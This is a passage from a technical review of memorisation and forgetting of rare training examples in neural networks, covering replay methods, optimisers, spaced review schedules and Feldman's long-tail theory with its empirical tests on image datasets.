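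The usual learning-rate schedule therefore has a benefit and a possible drawback for retaining rare material. Chang and colleagues found slower forgetting late in pretraining, when the learning rate was low. But that phase also produces a sharper model, which fine-tuning damages more easily. The evidence for this damage concerns broad skills, and a rare fact might behave differently.

### Spare capacity and replay

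A low learning rate cannot protect old material if the model has no room for new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that current language models can store two to four bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with six million parameters could hold only 12 to 24 million bits, which helps explain why the English-language models that had trained longest had so little room for Spanish.

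The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty for changing earlier predictions, and gave each model up to 100 passes through the Spanish data to reach a target loss. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models kept more English but never reached the target.

Where there is room, replay removes most of the forgetting. Replay means including old data in the new training, and its simplest form adds a second term to the loss:

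$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old data receives. The old data can be synthetic. In one test, a model with two million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after another. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. When the model generated its own practice problems for the earlier tasks before starting each new one, it kept all the earlier skills.

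The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with one billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated the decline on three tests of science and general knowledge. Real pretraining text from another family of models worked equally well with this penalty. Training on that real text as ordinary data instead made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn a third kind of text.

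These results concern broad skills. Self-generated replay is poorly suited to rare facts, because a model that rarely generates a fact will rarely retrain on it. If a fact appears in one in a million training documents, a sample of 100,000 generated documents will probably not contain it, and the penalty will protect it only as far as it shares parameters with things that do appear in the sample.

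Replay can also improve learning of the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on four billion tokens, only four million of them from a scarce target domain. They compared a final stage of only target data with one that mixed in general text, and shortened the first stage to keep the total number of steps the same. Mixing lowered the loss on unseen target text. Matching that loss without mixing would have taken 1.09 times as much target data for code, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.87 times for instructions.

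Mixing in general text lengthens the gaps between target examples, yet the model ends up better at the target domain. This fits poorly with a simple view of forgetting, in which any general text between two rare examples is harmful. Huang and colleagues also found that evenly spread examples did better than bunched ones. Very long gaps may allow forgetting, but training only on a small dataset encourages the model to fit that dataset's peculiarities. In the test on code, replay stopped helping when three quarters of the target data had already appeared in the first stage.

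### Optimisers and weak signals

The AdEMAMix optimiser keeps each gradient in use for much longer than Adam does. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, combine two running averages of past gradients. The fast one works as in Adam, with the six or so most recent gradients carrying half the total weight. In the slow one a gradient's weight shrinks by only one part in 10,000 per step, and it takes about 6,930 gradients to make up half. The update is

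$$\text{update} \propto \frac{m_{\text{fast}} + \alpha\, m_{\text{slow}}}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $v$ is Adam's average of squared gradients and $\alpha$ is usually between 4 and 10.

Pagliardini and colleagues report that a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained with the optimiser AdEMAMix reached about the same loss after 101 billion tokens as one trained with the standard version of Adam did after 197 billion. They also report that models forget training data more slowly with AdEMAMix. They measured loss on general training text, so this does not show that models retain particular rare facts for longer.

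The way the optimiser works may explain this. With $\alpha = 8$, a new gradient enters the fast average with a weight of 0.1 and the slow term with a weight of only 0.0008, but the slow term keeps applying it for tens of thousands of steps. After 1,000 steps, 90% of its slow contribution is still to come, and after 10,000 steps, 37% is. Part of what looks like retention may therefore be delayed learning, in which the optimiser stores the gradient and gradually applies it to the parameters. A forgetting curve measured from a single exposure would not distinguish retention from delayed learning. In either case, the delay could help the model accumulate learning from widely spaced examples, because their contributions would overlap.

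Another optimiser, Muon, strengthens weak signals within an update. Many of a language model's parameters form matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one in the output. Muon keeps the patterns but gives them all the same strength:

$$B = U S V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad O = U V^\top$$

The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths. If a common association contributes a pattern of strength 10 and a rare one contributes a separate pattern of strength 0.1, both have strength 1 after this step. If the patterns overlap, they separate less cleanly.

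In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the optimisers Muon and Adam in pretraining a model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, the loss on unseen text was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Using Muon only on the parts of the model that earlier research had identified as storing associations between facts, and Adam on the rest, lowered the loss to 3.59, about 94% of the improvement from using Muon throughout. Using Muon only on the parts that decide which words attend to which gave a loss of 3.89.

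In a separate test of factual knowledge, where some facts appeared far more often than others, both optimisers did well on the common facts and Muon did better on the rare ones. Wang and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer model of memory, that Muon learns common and rare items at similar rates however the model represents them, while Adam's results depend on the representation. These findings concern learning during training and leave open how long rare facts last, because equalising the patterns also strengthens weak patterns in batches without the rare fact, and some of those patterns may interfere with it.

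### Choosing when to review

Uniform replay treats all old examples alike, although models forget some much faster than others. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheduling rule from vocabulary-learning software. The model reviews an example after one step, then after six more, and each later interval is the previous one multiplied by a factor that starts at 2.5. If the model keeps predicting the example fairly well, the intervals are 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. If it predicts the example badly, the interval returns to one step.

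The researchers continued pretraining two models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Llama 3.2 (three billion), on recent Wikipedia text and code. They reserved up to 20% of each batch for older examples, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy on the older Wikipedia material.

| Training | TinyLlama | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
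| New data only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Uniform replay | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Scheduled review | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Scheduled replay beat uniform replay by 23.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 5.4 in the larger. Replaying the old examples that the model currently predicted worst, without a schedule, raised TinyLlama's accuracy only to 27.4%. This suggests that the gain from scheduling doesn't come only from extra practice on difficult examples.

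The large figure for TinyLlama should be treated with caution. The questions followed a standard four-option test format, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 11.7% is below that, which points to a problem with how the model answers as well as with what it remembers. Some of the 23.8 points may therefore reflect a preserved ability to handle multiple-choice questions. The effect was also oddly sensitive to the share of old data. With scheduled review, accuracy was 49.6% when old examples filled 20% of the batch, but 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. If the schedule worked by reinforcing fading facts, raising the share from 20% to 35% should not have undone the benefit.

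Another result raises the same doubt. In the larger model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 6.8% with uniform replay, but only to 38.8% without any replay. Atreya and colleagues suggest that interference may explain this but have no direct evidence for it, and the figures come from one training run per method.

The comparison also confounds timing with the number of exposures per example, because scheduled review repeats fragile examples more and stable ones less. A control run could repeat each example as many times as the schedule did, but at random points in training. Any remaining advantage of the schedule would then come from timing.

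*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested replay at widening intervals during fine-tuning on sequences of up to 15 language tasks. It measured the intervals by how far the parameters had moved instead of by the number of steps. This is sensible because a thousand large updates can overwrite more than a thousand small ones. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, average performance across the five tasks of one benchmark was 72.9%, against 65.1% for replay at fixed intervals. But *FOREVER* also adds a penalty for moving away from earlier parameters, so the difference does not isolate the effect of timing.

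### Early exposure to later data

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model retains a specialist subject better if its pretraining included some of the material. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on one subject, such as music, and then on another, such as chemistry. They measured retention by the loss on unseen music text after the chemistry stage.

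In the first experiment, the models trained on the music data until they stopped improving. By then, mixing some of that data into pretraining had made almost no difference to their loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen music data during pretraining had a lower loss on music than those that hadn't. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on a subject but differ in how much they forget after training on something else.

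These models had also trained on more music text in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model made one pass through the music data and only the share seen during pretraining varied. Models that saw more of the data during pretraining did worse on music immediately after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage. The researchers conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that order alone changes retention, because the number of exposures was fixed.

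The music result may be consistent with the first-quarter result in *Hubble*, where models lost the early texts, because the two experiments arranged their data differently. The early texts in *Hubble* never reappeared, whereas most of the music models were trained on music again after pretraining. The tests also differ, since a model can predict unfamiliar music text well without remembering any particular passage.

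A simplified network with two linear layers suggests how early exposure could work. The strength of a feature in this network is a product $ab$ of one weight from each layer, and training towards a target strength $\beta$ changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto b(\beta - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto a(\beta - ab)$$

If both weights are zero, neither can start to grow. In this model, pretraining without music therefore never develops features used only for music. Later training on music must then change features that other subjects also use, and training on chemistry changes them again. If pretraining includes music, the network develops separate features for it. Chemistry text does not activate these features, so training on chemistry does not change them.

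In a real network the weights start small but not at zero, so features can still develop late, but slowly. The simplified network also has room for every feature, unlike the narrow encoders of Huang and colleagues, in which even unrelated tasks displace one another. Even so, the mechanism resembles accumulation, because early examples leave a weak feature that later training can build on. But the theory starts from a feature of the whole subject, so it does not require the network to memorise individual examples first.

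Early exposure also helped when the first specialism was instruction following, and in models with one billion parameters. Mixing 1% of general text into the specialist stage improved retention further in the small models but had a weaker effect in the larger ones. The researchers included at most one full pass of the specialist data in pretraining, so the effect of repeating it many times there is unknown.

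## Feldman's argument that rare examples must be memorised

The experiments so far measure how long models keep rare material, but not whether keeping it helps them with new cases. Feldman argued mathematically in 2019 (published in 2020) that keeping it does help. His argument starts with a learner that has to decide what to do with an example it has seen only once.

### A learner that does not know what is rare

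The simplest version of the model has $N$ items, each with one correct label. An item stands for a whole subpopulation, so two photographs of penguins count as the same item. The training set has $n$ samples, and frequent items are more likely to appear in it.

The learner starts with information about which labels are plausible and a list of possible frequencies, called the prior. The prior describes how many items are common and how many are rare, but not which ones. To generate a learning problem, Feldman draws a frequency from this list for each item, independently at random, and rescales the frequencies to add up to one. Every item is therefore equally likely to be common before the learner sees any data.

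An item that appears forty times in the training set is clearly common, but it is unclear how rare an item is if it appears only once. It may belong to a group with a frequency of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Such a group would appear about once in the training set and about once in the next $n$ cases. Feldman calls these examples atypical. The item may instead be an outlier from a group so rare that the learner will probably never see it again. Each outlier had only a tiny chance of being in the sample, but if there are enough of them, some will be.

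One of the paper's examples has two kinds of item, each making up half the data. For a training set of 10,000 samples, there are 5,000 atypical items, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and 50 million outliers, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. About 6,800 items will appear exactly once in the training set, of which roughly 5,000 are outliers and 1,800 are atypical. Getting all of these outliers wrong would raise the error on new cases by 0.005 percentage points, while getting all of these atypical items wrong would raise it by about 18 points.

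A learner that knew the true frequencies could therefore ignore the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. But outliers and atypical examples each appear only once in the training set, so a learner that skips outliers must skip atypical examples too. Feldman calculates that an algorithm that fits only half of this training set has an error more than 13 points above the best achievable. To avoid this extra error, the algorithm has to memorise thousands of labels that will never be useful.

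### The theorem

The main theorem puts a price on every training example that an algorithm fails to fit. For any algorithm $A$ and any training set $Z$,

$$\text{err}(A \mid Z) \;\ge\; \text{opt}(Z) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \tau_\ell \cdot \text{errn}_Z(A,\ell)$$

Here $\text{err}(A \mid Z)$ is the algorithm's expected error on new cases after training on $Z$, averaged over all the frequencies and labellings that could have produced $Z$. The term $\text{opt}(Z)$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach with the same training set. The number of different items that appear exactly $\ell$ times in $Z$ and that the trained model still labels wrongly is $\text{errn}_Z(A,\ell)$. Finally, $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared $\ell$ times in $n$ samples:

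$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}$$

The averages are over the possible frequencies $\alpha$ of a single item. The factor $\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$ is proportional to the chance that an item of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly $\ell$ times, so the formula is a weighted average of $\alpha$, with more weight on values that make $\ell$ appearances more likely.

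The proof starts from the model's error, which is the sum, over all items, of the item's frequency times the chance that the model labels it wrongly. Frequencies and labels are independent in this setting, so how hard an item is to label gives no information about how common it is. Each mislabelled training item therefore adds its expected frequency, $\tau_\ell$, to the error. For items that never appeared in training, the best any algorithm can do is choose the most probable label, which the optimal algorithm does.

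The argument compares an algorithm with the best possible one rather than with a perfect predictor. This matters because even the best algorithm makes many mistakes when much of the data is new to it. In the example with two kinds of item and two possible labels, its error is over 25%. The best algorithm also doesn't need to know the list of frequencies, and it fits every training label whatever the tail looks like.

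### The price of ignoring a singleton

For singletons the price is $\tau_1$, and its size depends on how much of the data comes from items with a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman proves that

$$\tau_1 \ge \frac{W}{5n}$$

for large $n$ and $N$, where $W$ is the share of the data that comes from items with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. A long-tailed prior has items at every level of rarity, so $W$ is substantial and $\tau_1$ is of order $1/n$.

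In the earlier Zipf example, with 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons. Items in the relevant range make up about 16% of the data, so the bound gives a $\tau_1$ of at least $0.03/n$. The exact formula gives $0.47/n$, so the bound is very loose here. The rarest item has a frequency of $0.09/n$, so a singleton is on average about five times as common as the rarest item.

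Singletons vary widely around this average. In the same example, about 57% of them have a frequency below $1/(3n)$, but these account for only about 22% of the error added by ignoring singletons. The learner could reasonably skip these rarer ones if it could identify them.

Failing to memorise singletons adds almost no error if no items have frequencies near $1/n$, even when there are many singletons. Suppose that 100 common items make up half the data and 100 million equally rare ones make up the other half. About half of 10,000 samples would be singletons, but each would account for only one in 200 million future cases. Getting all 5,000 wrong would add 0.0025 percentage points to the error rate. Memorisation therefore matters for items in the middle of the tail, which are rare enough to appear once in the training data but common enough to appear again.

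### How much error this adds up to

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a training set has 10,000 samples, 2,000 of them singletons, and the expected frequency of a singleton's group is $0.5/n$, or one in 20,000. A model that gets every singleton wrong then has an excess error of at least

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{0.5}{10{,}000} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. An expected frequency of $0.5/n$ could arise if half of the singletons came from groups with a frequency of $1/n$ and the other half from groups that never recur. The whole loss would then come from 1,000 useful examples that the learner could not separate from 1,000 useless ones.

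A model that has not memorised the singletons can still guess some of their labels. With ten equally likely classes, it guesses one in ten correctly, so the loss in accuracy falls to 9 points. With two classes, the loss falls to 5 points. If the model could predict 70% of the labels from the rest of the data, the loss would be 3 points.

Feldman's estimates use the Zipf example. With ten classes, a model that does no better than chance on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. With two classes, its error is about 4 points above an optimum of 8.5%. All of the optimal algorithm's errors come from items that never appeared in the training set, which make up about 17% of new cases. Singletons therefore account for a large part of the avoidable error, but memorising them does not reduce the larger error on unseen items.

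### From fitting to memorising

So far the theorem is about fitting, and a model can fit a label without memorising it if the rest of the data already implies the answer. The link between the two comes from the memorisation score, the difference in accuracy on an example between models trained with it and without it. Rearranging that definition gives

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{included}] = \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{removed}] - \text{mem}$$

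Suppose models get an example wrong 90% of the time when it is not in their training data. If the training method keeps the example's memorisation score at or below 0.5, models trained on that example must still get it wrong at least 40% of the time. Methods that can impose such a cap include regularisation, which penalises complicated models, and compression, which makes finished models smaller.

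Feldman calculates what a cap of 0.5 costs with ten classes, Zipf frequencies and labels that are unpredictable without an example.

| Items | Samples | Error of the optimal algorithm | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Capping memorisation reduces accuracy more than twice as much with a fifth of the samples, and about twice as much with five times as many items. The same cap can therefore be unfair when a dataset combines a large group of people with a smaller one, because it can reduce accuracy much more for the smaller group. It can also reduce accuracy more for a group whose members are more varied.

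Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model depends very little on any single example, also limits memorisation. With ten classes, a memorisation cap of 0.5 lowers accuracy as much as a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = \ln 6 \approx 1.8$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which private training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the same models without privacy. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. The theory predicts a gap, but not its size for these datasets, and Feldman expects better methods to close part of it.

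Another experiment from 2017, by Arpit and colleagues, suggested that memorisation was unnecessary, because some forms of regularisation made networks much worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of these regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, although their accuracy on test images was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. The exceptions were two methods that left accuracy on the real training labels at around 97%. With those two, networks that fitted random labels less well also did worse on the test images.

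### Wrong labels and similar cases

Real datasets contain mistakes, and a mislabelled singleton looks just like a correctly labelled one. Fitting a singleton is still the best choice as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. Not fitting it adds expected error in proportion to the gap between the probability that its label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. If these are 90% and 4%, the added error is $0.86\,\tau_1$. This argument does not extend to mistakes in common groups. One sparrow labelled "penguin" among a hundred correctly labelled sparrows is plainly an error, and memorising it can only do harm.

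Photographs also never recur exactly, which is a problem for the simple version of the model. If the same penguin photograph will never come up again, a classifier's answer on it has no effect on the classifier's future error. Someone could even alter a good classifier to mislabel all its training photographs without changing its accuracy on other photographs.

Feldman therefore adds an assumption, called coupling, that the model's predictions on a training example resemble its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. If these predictions differ by at most $1-\lambda_\ell$, the added error for each mislabelled subpopulation becomes $\lambda_\ell \tau_\ell$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, the loss of 10 points in the illustrative example becomes a guaranteed loss of only 6.

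Coupling is easy to justify for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If the members of a group are all closer to one another than to anything else, $\lambda_1$ equals 1. Feldman also proves that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers when the data has many more dimensions than examples and different groups point in nearly unrelated directions. There is no proof for deep networks, only the observation that their last layers behave somewhat like both methods.

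Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which effectively means that what a model learns from one penguin affects what it predicts for the next. Someone who doubts the value of memorising would mainly dispute this.

### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's argument is about memorising labels, but language models sometimes reproduce whole passages, including phone numbers and addresses that are useless for predicting other text. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to cover this kind of detail.

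In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. Each cluster has a small set of positions where the bits are fixed, and the other bits are random. A new member of the cluster therefore matches an old one at all the fixed positions and about half of the others. With many examples of a cluster, the learner can identify the fixed positions because they never change, and discard the rest. With only one example, it cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to store nearly all the bits to recognise the next member reliably.

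A second task is closer to language modelling. Each group has its own hidden string, and a training example consists of the group's name and the opening of that string, cut off at a random point and possibly containing errors. The learner must predict the bit that follows the cut. Because the next question about the group may cut the string at a different point, any bit of the training example could be the answer.

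For both tasks, Brown and colleagues prove that every learner close to the best achievable accuracy satisfies

$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$$

Here $X$ is the training set, $M$ is the trained model and $P$ is the true distribution of the data. The left side is the number of bits that someone who already knows $P$ would learn about the training set from $M$. All of that information is irrelevant to the task, because the best possible predictor depends only on $P$. The right side means that this number is at least a fixed fraction of the $nd$ bits in the training set. On the next-bit task, a learner that approaches optimal accuracy must encode almost everything about a large subset of its examples.

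The result does not depend on the type of model or the training method. It does not imply that an attacker could extract the details, but Brown and colleagues showed that this is practical for simple models. They trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on artificial cluster data, and an attacker who could only query the classifiers recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

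The proofs assume that the clusters are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for text or images, and expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. For example, a language model trained on many addresses can predict fairly well which parts of a new one are likely to matter, so it may be able to discard irrelevant details much earlier than a learner in the cluster task.

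### Fitting noise in regression

A model can also need to fit its training data closely when the data has no rare groups. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) studies linear regression, in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The number of inputs per example is $\gamma > 1$ times the number of training examples. The paper treats low training error as memorisation, because a model whose mean squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ must have fitted some of the noise.

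They show that the best predictor has a training error of about

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1 - 1/\gamma}$$

when the noise is small and the inputs are uncorrelated. If there are twice as many inputs as examples and the noise variance is 0.01, this comes to about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise. Once a method's training error is well above this level, its error on new cases grows at least in proportion to it. Cheng and colleagues prove this for all methods that are linear in the training answers, and for essentially any method if the noise and the true weights follow a bell curve.

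The reason is similar to the one for singletons. When there are more input variables than examples, each example carries some information about a direction that no other example covers. Its label is the learner's only evidence about that direction, and if the noise is small, the learner can rely on that evidence almost fully.

The same theorem shows that a perfect fit is unnecessary. Fitting more closely than the threshold brings no further benefit, and ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the weights slightly, achieves the best possible error without matching the training answers exactly. But a perfect fit does very little harm. In the example just given, it raises the error on new cases by about 0.0004, on a total of about 0.5. The result therefore supports fitting the training data very closely, but provides little evidence on whether to fit it exactly.

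### Two classifiers and a rare group

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, built a small model of data with one rare group and compared two classifiers on it. Their motivating example is a set of film reviews in which most negative reviews contain mostly negative phrases, but a few are full of praise until the last line.

In the model, positive examples form a round cloud of points centred at $\mu$. A share $p$ of the negative examples form a cloud centred at $-\mu$, and the rest form one centred at $3\mu$, so the positive cloud lies between them. A linear classifier draws a single straight boundary, so it can't separate the positive cloud from both negative ones. Its error stays close to $(1-p)/2$ or above, however far apart the clouds are and however many dimensions the data has. The second classifier allows for two negative clouds, and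 its error approaches zero as the clouds move apart.

For instance, suppose 10% of the negative examples are atypical and the distance from the origin to $\mu$ is three times the spread of a cloud. With enough data, the linear classifier gets about 5.4% of new cases wrong and the other classifier about 0.2%. The gap narrows as the rare group shrinks, as the long-tail theory predicts.

Bolatov and colleagues attribute the second classifier's success to its ability to memorise rare examples, but their set-up weakens this interpretation. The classifier is built with the second negative cloud's share and its location, at three times $\mu$, already specified. It only has to estimate $\mu$, which it could do from the common examples alone. In a further theorem, they vary the share of rare examples in the training data while keeping the test data the same. With a distance of twice the spread, the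 comparison favours the second classifier until rare examples make up fewer than about one in 80 trillion of the negative training examples, by which point the training set would contain none. The result shows what a model loses if it cannot represent a rare group, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' argument about width than to an argument for remembering particular examples.

They also caution that real data may be more complicated than three clouds, and that their two classifiers make stronger assumptions about the data than neural networks do.

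### When memorising is not required

More data can remove the need to memorise. If $N$ groups are equally common, about 37% of $N$ samples are the only one from their group, compared with about 14% of $2N$ samples. Once the number of samples reaches the order of $N \log N$, there are probably no such singletons. In the cluster task, Brown and colleagues find that a learner with enough examples of each cluster can use a far smaller model, because it only has to record the fixed positions. With 1,000 training strings of a million bits each, and ignoring constants, the model needs a few hundred thousand bits instead of a billion.

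Whether this happens in practice depends on how long the tail of rare groups is. A growing dataset eventually covers every group several times if the number of groups is limited. But if new kinds of case keep appearing, a larger dataset contains new singletons as well as more examples of the old kinds, and the learner still faces the same choice about those singletons.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) examines whether natural learning problems require memorisation or whether it is only a by-product of particular algorithms. It measures memorisation as the information that a model contains about its training set, and concludes that memorisation is necessary in certain high-dimensional problems with yes-or-no features when the learner has only one relevant example. Such an example is a singleton, and the result fits the finding of Brown and colleagues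 that the need to store details is greatest when examples are scarce.

Some results show a need to memorise without relying on a long tail. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies problems in which the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. These are among the best-behaved problems in machine learning, and one might expect a good learner to need only a summary of the data. The paper counts an example as memorised if an adversary who sees the trained model can tell with high confidence that the example was in the training set.

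Reaching an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Attias and colleagues construct a problem in which every learner that reaches this accuracy has some data distribution on which the adversary can identify on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ training examples. A learner that uses no more data than it needs must therefore memorise a constant fraction of it on that distribution. If the loss curves upwards sufficiently in every direction, the number of examples needed and the number identified both fall to the order of $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000.

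This theorem makes memorisation look harder to avoid than Feldman's does, but it supports a weaker claim about how useful memorisation is. An adversary may recognise an example from a slight trace in the parameters, and the proof doesn't show that this trace improves predictions on similar cases. The theorem also relies on worst-case data distributions chosen to defeat each learner, whereas Feldman's long-tail argument concerns average performance on plausibly distributed data.

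A learner also need not memorise rare examples if it can find a rule that predicts their labels. When it can work out a singleton's label from the other examples, the memorisation score is close to zero, and the theorem does not require a higher one. In the comparison task of Huang and colleagues, a model that has found the hidden order of the symbols fits every training pair without memorising any of them. However, Feldman notes that labels may follow a simple rule that no efficient algorithm could discover, and for a practical learner such labels are as unpredictable as random ones.

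The theorem doesn't address the accumulation claim, because under it, failing to fit an example would raise the generalisation error by the same amount whether or not that example could have helped the learner find a rule.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not depend on the order or timing of training, so it gives the same added error for a model that never fitted a singleton as for one that fitted it early and then forgot it.

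The formula can still indicate how much forgetting would increase error. In the Zipf example, failing on an item adds about $0.47/n$ to the expected error if the item appeared once, $1.1/n$ if it appeared twice and $2.0/n$ if it appeared three times. Failing on all the singletons would add about 8 percentage points, before allowing for lucky guesses, and failing on all the items that appeared twice would add another 4. A model that loses most of what it gains from a single exposure, as the language models in the forgetting experiments did, can fail on both groups after long gaps.

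Applying these numbers to language models requires some caution, because the theorem counts wrong labels in a classification task, where each case has one correct answer. A sentence can have many acceptable continuations, and a language model is trained to assign them suitable probabilities. A question about a rare fact is closer to classification, since it has one right answer and other documents may not reveal it. But the coupling assumption is still needed, because a fact that appears once in the training data helps with later questions only if the model can use it in a different wording.

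The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the error of a model that does not memorise. It does not guarantee that a network which fits all its singletons will do well on similar examples. That depends on how strongly real networks couple such examples and on how many singletons in real datasets come from groups that recur. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested both on image datasets.

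## Tests of whether memorised examples help on new cases

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests whether real networks behave as Feldman's theory predicts, using three sets of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 has 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs.

### Estimating memorisation and influence

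Measuring memorisation scores for 50,000 images by leaving out one image at a time would take around five million training runs to get the error on each score down to about 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang found a way to use every run for every image. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, 4,000 on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet, and gave each model a random 70% of the training images. Any one image is therefore in the training data of about 70% of the models and absent from the rest. The estimate of its memorisation score is

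$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k]$$

where $h_k$ is a model picked at random, $I_k$ is the subset it trained on, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image and its label. The same models show how training image $i$ affects accuracy on a test image $x'_j$ with label $y'_j$. This is its influence:

$$\widehat{\text{infl}}(i,j) = \Pr_k[h_k(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \notin I_k]$$

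Suppose 2,800 of 4,000 models were trained on a certain photograph of a penguin and the other 1,200 were not. If 2,744 of the models trained on it label it correctly, and 216 of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. If 1,680 of the models trained on it and 420 of the others correctly label a test photograph of another penguin, its influence on the test photograph is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, with a standard error below 0.02.

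CIFAR-100 has about five million pairs of training and test images from the same class, so chance alone will produce some fairly large estimates of influence. Feldman and Zhang therefore counted a pair as high-influence only if the memorisation score was at least 0.25 and the influence at least 0.15. They found 1,095 such pairs with one set of 2,000 models and 1,062 with a separate set of 2,000, and about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

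Using random subsets slightly changes what the score measures. Suppose only two photographs in a dataset show penguins, and either one is enough for a model to recognise the other. Removing one from the full dataset would make no difference, so its true score is zero. But about 30% of the subsets that leave out one photograph also leave out the other, so each gets an estimated score of about 0.3. Some images with high estimates are therefore rare but not singletons.

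### Removing memorised images

In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images, or 36%, had a memorisation score above 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Memorisation played a much smaller role in MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many more examples. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures.

Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The gap is modest partly because the random sample also contains about a third of the memorised images. In addition, some memorised images are mislabelled, and removing those should raise accuracy.

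The random sample controls for the number of images but not for the information in them. Unusual images contain information that the other images lack, so removing them would also hurt a learner that extracted general features from them without storing anything about any particular image.

The influence estimates provide a more specific test.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
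| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The bottom row is the most directly relevant to Feldman's argument, which relies on groups with only one example in the training data. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depended strongly on only one training image.

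The strongest influences, those above 0.4, almost always came from near-identical pictures or photographs taken together, which are accidents of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking pictures from different sources. Near-duplicates therefore probably make up less than a fifth of the pairs.

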